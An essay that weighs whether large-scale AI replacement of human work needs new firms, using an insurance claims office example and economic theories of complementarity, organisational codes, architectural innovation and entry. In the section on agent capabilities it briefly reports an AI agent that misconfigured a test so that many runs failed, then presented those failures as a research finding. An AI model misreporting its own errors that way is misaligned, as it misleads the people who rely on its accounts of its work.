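# Why replacing human work with AI may require new firms

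## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some economists and writers argue that AI will replace human workers on a large scale mainly in new companies, because existing companies have arranged nearly everything they do around people. The writer Gwern Branwen writes in *Automation As Colonization Wave* (2021) that existing companies and their processes are "so hardwired to use humans as the basic building block" that someone has to rethink them before they can exploit what AI makes possible.

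In the note, Branwen blames inertia for productivity growing so slowly while computers, and then AI, became so powerful. A company settles into a local optimum, an arrangement that no small change improves even though a quite different one would do better. It tends to stay there until something like a crisis forces the larger change. Branwen's example of the absurd results is robotic process automation, software that clicks through the same screens and fills in the same forms a clerk would. The note takes its title from a 2019 post by Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, which describes automation spreading from one task to its neighbours.

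A longer essay by Branwen, *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* (2024), adds an argument from selection. Companies with large gaps that only an AI could fill would have lost out long ago to companies whose gaps people could fill, since companies could hire only people. Existing companies therefore have few "AI-shaped holes", and society may need entirely new organisations while the old ones go through "decades of bleeding". Branwen hedges this last step with "potentially", and supports it with brief analogies to steam and the Internet and one personal case. Branwen was spending about $50 a month on AI and would gladly have spent $1,000 on a system that turned a one-sentence idea into a finished draft, in the right style and in the right place on the website. Branwen thought the models of 2024 could probably have done this if someone had rebuilt the whole writing process around them. Some of the obstacles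 were restrictions that AI vendors imposed, but the rebuilding was also too much trouble, even for someone who works alone and has no department defending its territory.

### An insurance claims office

Suppose a customer reports a car accident to an insurer's claims office. An intake clerk opens a file, a policy clerk checks the cover, an adjuster estimates the repair from photographs, a supervisor approves the amount and a payments clerk sends the money. Each of the five spends 20 minutes on the file, and it sits for a day before each hand-off, so the claim takes 100 minutes of work and four days of waiting.

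Now the insurer gives everyone an AI assistant that halves the working time to 50 minutes, but the customer still waits four days. The insurer may well save on wages, since an office with forty people at each desk could manage with fewer, but it still needs all five kinds of desk, and the supervisor still signs every file.

The gain may be smaller than the halved working time suggests. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the fact that doing one task often makes a person better at a related one. An adjuster who has gone through the photographs can better judge a disputed estimate, so they keep looking at photographs that AI could have processed. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because it then becomes efficient to adopt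 the automation fully.

An insurer that designed the same work around AI would give each claim to an AI agent, a program in which an AI model pursues a goal through many steps and uses other software. The agent takes the customer's report, checks the policy and the photographs together, asks for anything missing, prices the repair and pays any amount below a limit set by the insurer. People handle claims that involve injuries, suspected fraud or contested liability, and those the agent is unsure about. Nobody approves ordinary claims, but a small group audits a sample of them and adjusts the limit. For ordinary claims, this would eliminate the four days of waiting and most of the five jobs.

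Vendors already sell parts of this design. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) describes a CLARA Analytics product that assigns a team of AI agents to each claim from the first notice of loss to resolution, and leaves the decisions to human adjusters. Cozmo AI told the journal that an early customer had cut the time for a property damage estimate from a day or two to under ten minutes. Shift Technology reports a 60 percent automation rate and 30 percent faster handling among early adopters. Shift's two figures would fit an office where files still wait for people, but the article doesn't define either one. All of these figures come from the vendors themselves.

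In a 2025 article, the consultancy BCG took the idea to its limit by asking insurance executives to imagine a rival that has no employees, charges half their premiums and settles claims within minutes. BCG added that no true AI-only firm yet existed in any industry.

### Terms and routes

The insurer with the five desks is an incumbent, a firm already operating in a market when a new technology arrives. An entrant is a firm that starts up or first enters the market after that. A workflow is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs and checks by which a firm produces something (*Workflows and Automation* uses the word more narrowly, for a cluster of tasks that a worker learns from doing together). When the insurer adds assistants to the desks, it is doing a retrofit, which means adding a new technology while leaving the order of tasks, roles and approvals largely unchanged. Reorganisation means changing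 the order of tasks, roles, approvals and reporting lines to suit the new technology.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. The further inventions can include new ways of organizing work, such as an insurance claims office without an approval desk. Different people have to work out such changes for insurance, payroll, and freight.

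A market can arrive at AI-based production by five routes:

1. An incumbent retrofits. BCG calls this using AI as a "bolt-on".
2. An incumbent reorganises fully, redesigning its workflows from end to end with the staff, customers and obligations it already has.
3. An incumbent sets up a separate unit. In BCG's version, which it calls the "greenfield" approach, a new business first copies the parts of the company that agents can most easily take over, and grows from there.
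4. A buyer acquires an existing firm and rebuilds it around AI, getting its customers and any licences in the bargain.
5. Founders start a new firm.

The separate unit and the rebuilt acquisition can both be designed from scratch, as a new firm is, but sorting companies by age will usually class them as old. Good results among old firms may therefore come from starting over rather than from reorganising the old workflow.

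### Three strengths of the claim

Branwen's wording can carry claims of quite different strength, and writers on the subject often run them together:

- (a) Incumbents reorganise slowly.
- (b) Entrants reach the better design first.
- (c) Large-scale replacement of human work happens only as entrants displace incumbents.

Claim (a) could be true and (b) false if entrants lack the data, licences or customers to find a better design sooner than incumbents. Even if both are true, (c) could be false, because a slow incumbent that still has most of the market may copy the entrant's design or buy the entrant.

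Evidence for slow reorganisation would be a long period in which incumbents had a capable technology but kept their old order of tasks. If many of them changed roles and approvals within a year or two of the tools becoming good enough, (a) would be wrong. It is hard to tell from outside whether the tools are good enough. An insurer that keeps its adjusters because AI misprices repairs is making a sound decision, but it looks the same as one that keeps them out of habit. According to a Claims Journal headline from September 2026, State Farm, a large American insurer, was adding 3,000 more claims jobs the next year. That could be inertia, or State Farm could simply have more claims to handle. Adoption rates don't settle the matter either, because a retrofit counts as adoption.

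Testing claim (b) requires comparing entrants and incumbents in the same market. The claim is supported if entrants with access to the same AI models as incumbents settle on a different workflow earlier and produce more per worker, or the same quality at lower cost. The comparison has to include entrants that failed and account for young firms choosing easy customers. For example, an insurer that accepts only simple claims will look efficient even if its workflow is no better. The claim fails if incumbents or their separate units reach the same workflow at about the same time, or if entrants mostly copy what incumbents worked out.

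Industry-wide figures are nearly useless for judging (c), because they can be the same with or without new firms. Suppose incumbent insurers need 10 workers per thousand claims and entrants need 2. If entrants take a quarter of the market and the incumbents change nothing, the industry average falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 8. It also falls to 8 if no entrant appears and every incumbent cuts its workers per claim by a fifth. Only a shift in market share from incumbents to entrants would support (c). Large cuts in labour per claim at incumbents that keep their customers would count against it, whether those incumbents reorganised or only retrofitted.

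One recent result looks like evidence against (c). *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines records of AI use with 34.8 million job postings by listed US companies, most of which are incumbents. It infers a company's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moves with the weekly volume of agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent, the six-month gap was 4.73 percent. The decline was mainly in non-senior jobs. So incumbents may already be hiring less because of agents, without entrants pushing them out. However, these are modest effects on advertised vacancies, not large-scale replacement of existing workers. A company may also advertise fewer jobs because it is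 losing business, and if entrants were taking that business, the results would support (c).

Branwen's essay gives two ways (c) could turn out to be false. AI might become able to replace a whole person, and an AI that can fill a person's role needs no new company around it. Or AI might do the reorganising. Branwen expected redesigning workflows to be among the first jobs people gave a sufficiently capable model. The claim that new firms are necessary is therefore partly about the period when AI can do much of the work but can neither fill a human role nor plan the reorganisation that would make it useful.

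The answer matters for predicting how fast jobs will disappear. If (c) holds, the pace depends on what the models can do, how quickly people found firms and how quickly those firms grow. Suppose an entrant starts with a thousandth of a market and doubles its share every year, which is very fast for an insurer. It would need eight years to reach a quarter of the market. A better model released in the third year would shorten that only if it helped the firm win customers or raise money sooner. Workers would also experience the change as their employer's decline rather than as a new system at work. If only (a) holds, the delay is the time existing companies take to reorganize, and a recession or a determined chief executive might shorten it.

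### What AI agents can do in December 2026

Organisation can be the constraint only if AI can already do much of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the longest software tasks on which the leading model succeeded about half the time had gone from roughly five hours to roughly twelve in the two and a half months to early 2026, with wide error bars. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the figure has reached about a working week and doubles about every 3.6 months.

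Agents also handle ordinary clerical software. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model fills in online forms and updates customer records, and reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told Anthropic's newest public model to start a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of human attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plausible service for equipment sales staff, with a marketing plan and prices. Mollick stopped there and doubted that the model could yet run the business alone, but guessed that it could with a few hours of human work a week.

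AI does worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A November follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

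Hong and colleagues read their result as a possible reason why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest, because work that is 65 percent right still needs a person to find and fix the rest. Branwen offers a rival explanation and a test that distinguishes the two, which is whether one could hand the task to a capable person who worked for free. If not, the obstacle is the organisation. Epoch's tasks pass that test because its staff do them every week, so the shortfall on those tasks is mostly due to the models.

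A redesigned claims office could tolerate a fair number of failures, provided that the agent recognised them and passed those files to a person. Agents are still unreliable at recognising their own failures. In one of Epoch's trials, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22 percent of its test runs returned no answer, and it reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Mollick's model noticed none of its mistakes itself, though it fixed them within minutes once he pointed them out. Any insurer whose agent behaved like that, including one founded this year, would have to keep people checking the ordinary claims too.

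## Why reorganising a firm can be harder than starting one

Suppose an AI agent became reliable enough to settle ordinary insurance claims without human review. An old insurer could buy it on the same day as a new one, and would have more claims to use it on. Economists and organisation theorists have several explanations for why the old insurer might still benefit less. Most of these explanations give good reasons to expect established firms to adapt slowly, but much weaker reasons to think that new firms are necessary.

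### Practices that pay only together

Two practices are complementary when adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain why factories were moving from mass production to flexible production of many goods, and adopting new equipment and new forms of organisation together.

The redesigned claims office combines three practices of this kind: an agent handles the whole file, ordinary claims need no supervisor's signature, and an audit team checks a sample. Suppose the old office earns 100 a month, in invented units, and earnings depend only on how many of these three changes the insurer has made.

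| Changes made | Earnings | Effect of the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| Any one | 95 | −5 |
| Any two | 97 | +2 |
| All three | 140 | +43 |

Any one change made alone makes things worse. If the agent handles the whole file but the supervisor still signs it, the queue for signatures remains, and the supervisor no longer has a clerk to ask about the file. If the insurer drops the signature but keeps the five desks, nobody catches the clerks' mistakes before payment. If the insurer only adds an audit team, the team rechecks files that a supervisor has just checked.

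A careful manager would pilot the three changes one at a time, and each pilot would lose 5. From those results, the manager would expect the full redesign to earn 85, when it would actually earn 140. If the manager kept the first change and added a second, earnings would rise by only 2 and remain below where they started. Going back to the old arrangement would then seem sensible. Testing one change at a time is normally good practice, but it misleads here because the value of each change depends on the other two.

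In Branwen's terms, both the old office and the full redesign are local optima. Much of Milgrom and Roberts's contribution was a mathematical way to analyse such choices without assuming that a firm can adjust its practices by small amounts or, roughly, that there is only one local optimum.

Under this theory, an incumbent that knows the complete redesign would earn 140 could make all three changes at once. A founder doesn't automatically know more about which design works best, and three yes-or-no practices give 8 possible designs, while ten give 1,024. But founders have no existing earnings of 100 to put at risk, and there can be many of them. If eight start-ups each try a different design, six earn less than the incumbents, one matches them by using the old design, and one earns 140. Few insurers would try all eight designs themselves, though a large one could test the complete redesign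 in a single regional office. Complementarity therefore makes incumbents likely to change slowly and gives entrants a fair chance of finding the better design first. Once somebody has shown that the design works, incumbents can copy it, provided they adopt all three changes.

*Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of European firms from 1992 to 1996, offers some evidence for this pattern. Firms that made piecemeal changes gained little, while the few that adopted the full set of new practices performed well. This is a correlation, and those few may have performed well because they were already well run, with the money and skill to change everything. Information technology was an exception, because it helped even without the other changes. AI is more like information technology than like a new reporting line, so adding it to an existing firm might bring enough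 benefit that nobody feels pressed to reorganise the rest of the firm.

### Codes that people share

A manager who knows the better design still has to get people to work within it. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that members of a firm communicate in a code, a private language whose categories convey what matters and leave out the rest. In *Language and economic organization*, Warglien traces this argument to the assumptions that people can process only so much information and that nobody can recover the effort of learning a code. A new code also works only when the sender and the receiver have learned it. Firms therefore change their codes slowly, and the codes continue to reflect the circumstances in which people first developed them.

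In *Codes in Organizations*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2005) built a formal model on Arrow's idea. A salesman describes a client's problem to an engineer, using one word from a small shared vocabulary. That word may cover several problems, and the engineer has to work out which one the client has. This takes longer when the word is broader. The best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and broad words for rare ones.

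Suppose an insurer's staff deal with four kinds of claim and can learn only two words for them. Dented cars make up 70 percent of claims, and injuries and the other two kinds make up 10 percent each. The best vocabulary has one word for dented cars and another for everything else. If diagnosis takes an hour for each kind of claim that a word covers, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3, or 1.6 hours. Then an AI agent takes over most of the dented cars, and injuries make up 70 percent of the claims left for people, with the other three kinds at 10 percent each. With the old words, the average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 2.8 hours. A new insurer would have one word for injuries and another for everything else, and would average 1.6 hours. The old insurer can switch to those words too, but an adjuster who switches before the others do will only confuse them.

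Warglien describes laboratory experiments that support this. Weber and Camerer (2003) had pairs of people refer to pictures of office scenes, and each pair developed its own shorthand. Performance dropped sharply when the experimenters merged people from different pairs, and participants underestimated the difficulty beforehand. This is a problem for an incumbent that buys a firm to rebuild it, and also for a start-up that hires its staff from five different insurers, so being new doesn't entirely avoid it.

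A later experiment by Selten and Warglien (2007) suggests that old firms may be less rigid. Pairs who had to describe a changing set of geometric figures developed languages with something like a grammar, which they could use for figures they had never seen. Warglien thinks this partly corrects Arrow's pessimism. By analogy, an old firm whose work has always varied may have a code that adapts to new work better than the firm's age would suggest.

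### Changes in how the parts fit together

Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out smaller, more reliable machines that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark tried to explain why such seemingly minor changes can do so much damage.

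Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of how each part of a product works (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts fit together (architectural knowledge). A company that makes ceiling fans already understands the blade, motor and controls of a portable fan. But in a portable fan the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the motor's size, the blade's dimensions and the airflow affect one another in new ways. They call this an architectural innovation because the parts stay much the same while the links between them change.

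Once an industry has settled on a standard design, engineers stop discussing how the parts fit together. Their knowledge of it remains in their habits, such as who meets whom every week, which information people ignore, and where they look first when something goes wrong. These habits save a lot of effort while the design lasts. When how the parts fit together changes, the groups working on the motor and the blade keep meeting as before, and they may not find out that they have been discussing the wrong things until a product fails.

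Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, chipmaking machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and expose the wafer to light. They interviewed over a hundred people and collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986. The industry went through four architectural changes, and each time an entrant took the lead. The old leaders had anticipated the new machines and nearly always invested heavily in them.

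Kasper Instruments is the clearest case. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. That year it introduced a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. This prevents damage to both but requires a very accurate gap. Kasper used a slightly modified version of the gap mechanism from its contact machine. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners. When Canon launched a much better machine, a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria for contact aligners and called it "merely a copy". Canon took 67 percent of sales in that generation of machines, and Kasper took 8 percent.

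An insurer could misjudge an AI agent in much the same way. If the insurer rates each desk by minutes of work per file, an AI assistant at every desk and an agent that handles the whole file look like two versions of the same product, because no desk's figures include the four days a file spends waiting between desks.

This case supports only limited conclusions. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural change, so its four changes of leader don't show how often incumbents lose. They also mention other causes of Kasper's decline, including trouble with high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of top management. Their theory concerns product design, and they only suggest that it might extend to work such as marketing and finance.

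Canon and Nikon, which led two of the four generations, were new to this market, but they were camera makers that had existed for decades. On this theory, a bank or a software company that moved into insurance would have the same advantage as a start-up, because it too would have no habits left over from the old claims office.

### Tasks next to automated tasks

In the 2019 post *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson attributes the delay to how tasks are arranged. Hanson counts two tasks as neighbours if the same person tends to do both, if information or objects pass from one to the other, if they happen close together in place and time, or if their details need coordinating. Automating a task tends to make the information around it more formal, the objects more standard and the environment more stable, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Hanson compares the process to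 colonization, in which settlers gain little from clearing land far from anyone they could trade with.

In the claims office, payment is probably already automated by software that requires an amount, an account number and a policy code. Approving the amount is a natural next step to automate, because the result already has to fit those fields. Handling a phone call from an injured customer is much further from the work that is already automated.

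Hanson's evidence comes from an analysis of how job automation changed over twenty years. The features that predicted which jobs would become more automated stayed the same, and the strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work. But the average job moved by about a third of a standard deviation towards features that suit automation. Both findings fit the slow spread Hanson describes, but they don't establish it. Employers may have standardised jobs for other reasons, such as making it easier to train replacements. Hanson says only that much of the increase in automation "may" be this slow spread.

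If Hanson is right, automation can lag far behind what the technology allows even after the technology stops improving. That supports the claim that incumbents automate slowly, but a new firm avoids only part of the delay. A new insurer can automate a whole block of neighbouring tasks at once and have its customers report accidents in a structured form from the first day. But it can't make hospitals, garages and police forces do the same, and it has to handle their documents just as older insurers do. Incumbents may even start ahead, since they already have some tasks automated. The theory may also describe older software better than today's AI, because a model that can read an untidy letter has less need for neighbouring tasks to supply structured data.

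### Rules that pile up with age

The explanations so far concern habits and layouts that a firm of any age might have. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) adds age as a factor, because firms accumulate rules as they get older.

In the model, a firm already runs one business, A, when it gets the opportunity to start another, B. Each business consists of identical units. Each unit's manager hires a limited number of workers, with more from the occupations that are most productive in that business. Every occupation also has a working style, meaning how much it emphasises things like attention to detail or adaptability. Style does not directly affect output. The style of a business is the average over its workers, and Δ is the difference between the styles of B and A.

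Crouzet and colleagues give the example of carmakers, which have struggled with software because it rewards flexibility, while hardware rewards preventing errors. Suppose hardware engineers score 0.2 for flexibility and software engineers score 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 90 percent of the engineers in the old business work on hardware, its average score is 0.26. If 60 percent of those in the new business work on software, its average score is 0.56. The gap between the two averages, |Δ|, is 0.3.

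A firm's rules come from past problems. In each period the firm faces one incident, which is equally likely to be any of a fixed number of kinds. The firm has to pay to resolve an incident of a new kind, but it can then write a rule, and the next incident of that kind costs nothing. With 100 kinds of incident, a firm that writes a rule for every new kind has about 10 rules after 10 periods and about 87 after 200. The owner knows that a new business may come along and that the rules will hamper it, but keeps adding them, up to some limit, because they save money in the meantime. Old firms therefore end up with long lists of rules.

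When an incident occurs in the new business, its managers propose a solution, and the managers of the old business object with probability |Δ|. An objection means a committee, in which the new managers must justify their solution against the existing rules, even if those rules have little to do with the problem. The time each committee takes is γ, which rises with the number of rules and therefore with age. All the managers of the new business share the committee work, so each loses a fraction γ|Δ| of their time. What remains is the productivity of the new business, relative to what it would be without conflicts:

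η = 1 − γ|Δ|

If |Δ| = 0.3, η is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for a young firm with γ = 0.2 and 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 for an old firm with γ = 0.8. In a five-day week, the young firm's managers spend 0.3 days in committees and the old firm's spend 1.2. If the two businesses had the same style, η would be 1 for both firms and age would make no difference. DuPont, for example, was over a hundred years old when it introduced nylon, but it already made rayon, and making nylon was similar.

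Lost productivity reduces a firm's expansion by a larger proportion than it reduces output per unit. Suppose a unit would produce 100 without conflicts and costs 70 in wages. If conflicts lower output to 94 in the young firm and 76 in the old one, the young firm earns 24 per unit and the old firm 6. Adding units gets more expensive as a firm grows, and in the model a firm opens units in proportion to this margin. If the firms are otherwise identical, the young one opens four times as many units, although it is less than a quarter more productive. In their tests on American data, which a later section covers, Crouzet and colleagues find that young firms outgrow old ones when new technology changes an industry's working style.

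To check whether rules pile up as companies age, a language model sorted employees' reviews of listed companies. Reviews of older companies mention rules more often and complain more about time-wasting meetings. The comparison adjusts for the year but not for company size, and older companies tend to be bigger. Complaints about meetings are also rare everywhere, at around 2 percent of reviews after subtracting the favourable ones. So γ probably does rise with age, but we can't tell from the reviews whether it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 or only to 0.25.

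The model strongly supports claim (a), slow reorganisation, if a smaller new business counts as slower change. It gives much weaker support to claim (c), displacement by entrants, because every firm in the model takes up the new business, and the old firms just run it on a smaller scale. In the model, the new business also operates alongside the old one, which keeps all its workers. An insurer that replaced its five desks would instead be closing business A as it opened business B, and the managers with an interest in the old rules would gradually leave. The conflict before they left might be worse than anything in the model.

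### A separate unit

All of the lost time in the model depends on the assumption that the old and new businesses share functions such as IT, production facilities, marketing and human resources. If an incumbent gives the new business its own version of each, the old managers have nothing to object to, and η returns to 1 however old the incumbent is.

Crouzet and colleagues respond to this with their definition of a firm. They count businesses with separate operations as separate firms even if they share investors, as Tesla and SpaceX do. By that definition, a technology that requires a fully separate unit requires a new firm. But the definition doesn't determine who will own the businesses that serve the market. If an old insurer opens a separate AI-based insurer and its customers move there, the parent has lost nothing to an outside entrant, even though the unit counts as a new firm.

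A separate unit gives up advantages such as the parent's brand and customer records. Suppose that access to these would raise each new unit's output by 40 percent. A unit that stayed inside the old firm, with η at 0.76, would then produce 0.76 × 1.4, or about 1.06, compared with 1 for a separate unit, so staying would be better despite the committees. The break-even point is a gain of about 32 percent. Most real units would probably be partly separate, with their own software, for example, but the parent's compliance department.

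Language is a further problem for a unit in this position. Crémer and colleagues find that when communication is difficult, two services do better with separate codes and a superior who translates between them. When organisations choose a shared code for themselves, it tends to favour whoever adopted it first. If a new unit must report in the parent's categories, those categories are therefore likely to suit the old business better. The parent must also recognise that the new design is worth a separate unit, which Kasper failed to do, and it may hesitate to fund a competitor for its own customers.

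### Firms that could copy their workers

A separate unit needs people who know the trade but won't bring the old rules with them, and such people may be scarce. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines companies that could make as many AI workers like this as they wanted. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, which goes well beyond the agents of 2026. Patel also gives only a 25 percent chance that it is roughly right about how such firms would work, so it is best read as a list of possible mechanisms.

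The main advantage of a firm of AIs is that it could copy its workers. A firm of people has to find and train each good engineer separately, while a firm of AIs could train one and run as many copies as its computing power allowed, all with the original's skill and judgment. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports, but a central AI could send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what each had learned. Patel also cites Branwen, who argues that successful companies can't reproduce themselves because they consist of people. A company of AIs could duplicate a successful division and put it to work in another market.

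Such a firm would avoid many of the difficulties described above. Its copies would share a code from the start. It could staff all eight versions of the claims office with identical workers, run them side by side and keep the one that earned 140. If its managers were all copies of one manager, they would have less reason to sit in committees.

That argument favours automated firms over human ones but doesn't settle who would own them. Patel's main example is an incumbent, Google, replacing 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Patel also expects private data and intellectual property to become a firm's main protection once anyone can copy labour. General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack the data from Tesla's cars. In insurance, the equivalent would be the incumbents' decades of claims records. Patel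 sees limits to automated firms as well. They would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were working, and outside shareholders would understand far less about the business than the AIs running it.

An insurer can already run the same agent on a thousand claims at once, but this copies the agent's weaknesses along with its skills. A human adjuster who overestimates hail damage overpays only on the claims they handle, while an agent with the same weakness could overpay on every hail claim after a storm.

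## When existing firms have the advantage

An existing firm that could reorganise as easily as a start-up might still choose not to, because it already earns money from the old arrangement. Economists have studied this choice since the 1960s, mostly by asking whether existing or new firms have more reason to invest in an invention. They have concluded that either can, depending on the conditions.

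### What each side stands to gain

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a cheaper production process than a newcomer would. Suppose the old process brings in a profit of 100 and the new one 140. The monopolist gains only 40, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer that took the whole market would gain 140. Economists call this the replacement effect. As Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), Arrow assumed that nobody could imitate the new process and that no rival threatened the monopolist.

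In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption about rivals. In their model, the monopolist and a newcomer bid for a patent on the new process. Suppose that if the newcomer won, it would earn 60 and the monopolist would earn 30. The newcomer would then bid up to 60. The monopolist would earn 140 with the patent and 30 without it, so it would bid up to 110. It wins because one monopolist earns more than two competitors do together. This is called pre-emption, and it needn't change how anything is produced. If using the new process cost the monopolist another 50, it would still outbid the newcomer, but it would leave the patent unused and go on earning 100.

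The result depends on the highest bidder being certain to get the patent and on the patent being the only way into the market. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent invests less than its challenger if research spending improves a firm's chances without guaranteeing success and the invention makes the old process worthless. Gilbert notes that if the old process remains a close substitute, there are plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

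An insurer can't buy the exclusive right to settle claims with AI agents, because vendors sell the same models to everyone. If an insurer bought a start-up to prevent it from competing, another could appear the next year. The insurer can still pre-empt new firms by reorganising before they enter the market, but only if reorganising is profitable.

### An entrant that makes the incumbent change

Suppose an insurer is worth $100 million with its old claims office and would be worth $140 million with a redesigned one. Switching costs $50 million, which would leave it with 90, so it waits. A founder can start an insurer with the new design for 70 and expects it to be worth at least 90, even if the incumbent responds. The founder enters and undercuts the incumbent, whose old way of working is now worth only 30. Switching would now make the incumbent worth 90, or 40 after the cost, so it switches.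 (The two firms can be worth 180 together because the entrant also takes customers from other insurers.)

The incumbent has lost more than half its value, but it is still in business and has eliminated most of its five desks. It would have kept the old office without the entrant. New firms can therefore be necessary for reorganisation even when claim (c), that entrants displace incumbents, is false.

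Changing two of the numbers gives quite different results. In the table, starting a firm still costs 70, and an entrant facing an incumbent that never switches is worth 120.

| | Entrant worth 90 if the incumbent switches | Entrant worth 60 if the incumbent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 50 | Entrant enters, then incumbent switches | Nobody enters or switches |
| Switching costs 70 | Entrant enters, incumbent keeps the old way and shrinks | Incumbent switches first, entrant stays out |

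If switching costs 50 and the entrant would end up worth 60, the founder foresees that the incumbent would switch in response and doesn't spend 70 to start the firm. The incumbent can keep its old office because the possibility of its switching is enough to deter entry. If switching costs 70, the incumbent wouldn't respond to an entrant, since switching would leave it with 90 − 70 = 20 instead of 30. But if switching first would keep the entrant out, the incumbent would have 140 − 70 = 70 instead of 30, so it reorganises before any new firm exists. Claim (c) fits only the remaining case, where switching is expensive and the entrant is strong enough to enter even if the incumbent switched first. Igami's estimates for hard disk drives, which a later section covers, measure how such motives balanced in a real industry.

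*Disruptive Timing* analyses a fuller version of this game, in which the new technology keeps improving and each firm gets better at whichever technology it uses. In one outcome, called "passing disruption", the entrant arrives early and the incumbent deliberately waits, then switches and shares the market. This happens when the new technology improves fast and both firms' costs are low. The incumbent is in more danger when the technology improves at a moderate rate, because it waits a long time, gets better at the old technology meanwhile, and so has more to give up by switching.

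Sharing the market may not amount to much, however. Under the paper's assumptions, an incumbent that switches after a delay of d ends up with this share of customers, where ℓ is how fast a firm learns from using the new technology:

incumbent's share = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓd))

In the paper's numerical example, ℓ is 1.2 and d is 3.14, so the incumbent ends up with about 2 percent. If ℓ were a tenth as large, with the same delay, it would end up with 41 percent. An insurer whose agents improve mainly because a vendor releases better models is closer to the second case, and can wait longer than one whose rivals learn a lot from every claim.

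Waiting may also make switching more expensive. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that incumbents can afford to rebuild their workflows but have little incentive to, while new firms have the incentive but less money. They expect incumbents to stop at partial automation until an entrant demonstrates a rebuilt workflow. Until then, every tool an incumbent fits to its old workflow is another it would have to replace if it switched. In the example, this could raise the cost of switching from 50 to 70, after which the incumbent would no longer respond to a strong entrant. The paper doesn't estimate how quickly these costs build up.

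### Assets an entrant lacks

The British records and electronics company EMI developed the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece explains such cases by how easily others can imitate an innovation and who owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service.

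Generic assets, such as ordinary factory equipment, are available to anyone. Specialised assets are tied to the innovation, while cospecialised assets and the innovation depend on each other, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. When imitation is easy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that rivals can't readily buy. Teece adds that these assets matter less while firms are still trying out different designs, but become critical once a standard design emerges and firms start to compete on price.

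AI products are often easy to imitate. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that general-purpose models can approximate much classifying, extracting, summarising and drafting. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that runs ordinary language models over its own archive to summarise case law. The firm is the first in its country to offer this service, but any competitor could soon copy it. *Going Headless?* (2026) allows for exceptions, such as a product that depends on training data competitors can't replicate, or on practical knowledge nobody has written down.

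A new insurer therefore needs to know which of the incumbents' other assets AI makes easier to obtain. Licences and capital stay about as scarce as before. An agent can fill in a licence application, but a regulator still has to grant the licence, and the insurer still needs enough money to pay claims after a bad storm. *Redrawing the AI Map* adds "accountability assets" to the list, which make a decision defensible afterwards. For example, an insurer that refuses a claim needs records that will stand up in court and somebody who answers for the decision.

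Data favors existing firms less clearly. The investor Gil suggested in *AI*, a post written before GPT-4, that incumbents' data might matter less once companies could start from models trained on the open internet. But Teece (2018) argued in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that access to good data becomes more valuable when anyone can get the software. Both could be right about insurance. A general model can read a repair estimate without being trained on the insurer's files, but setting a premium for teenage drivers in one city takes years of claims records.

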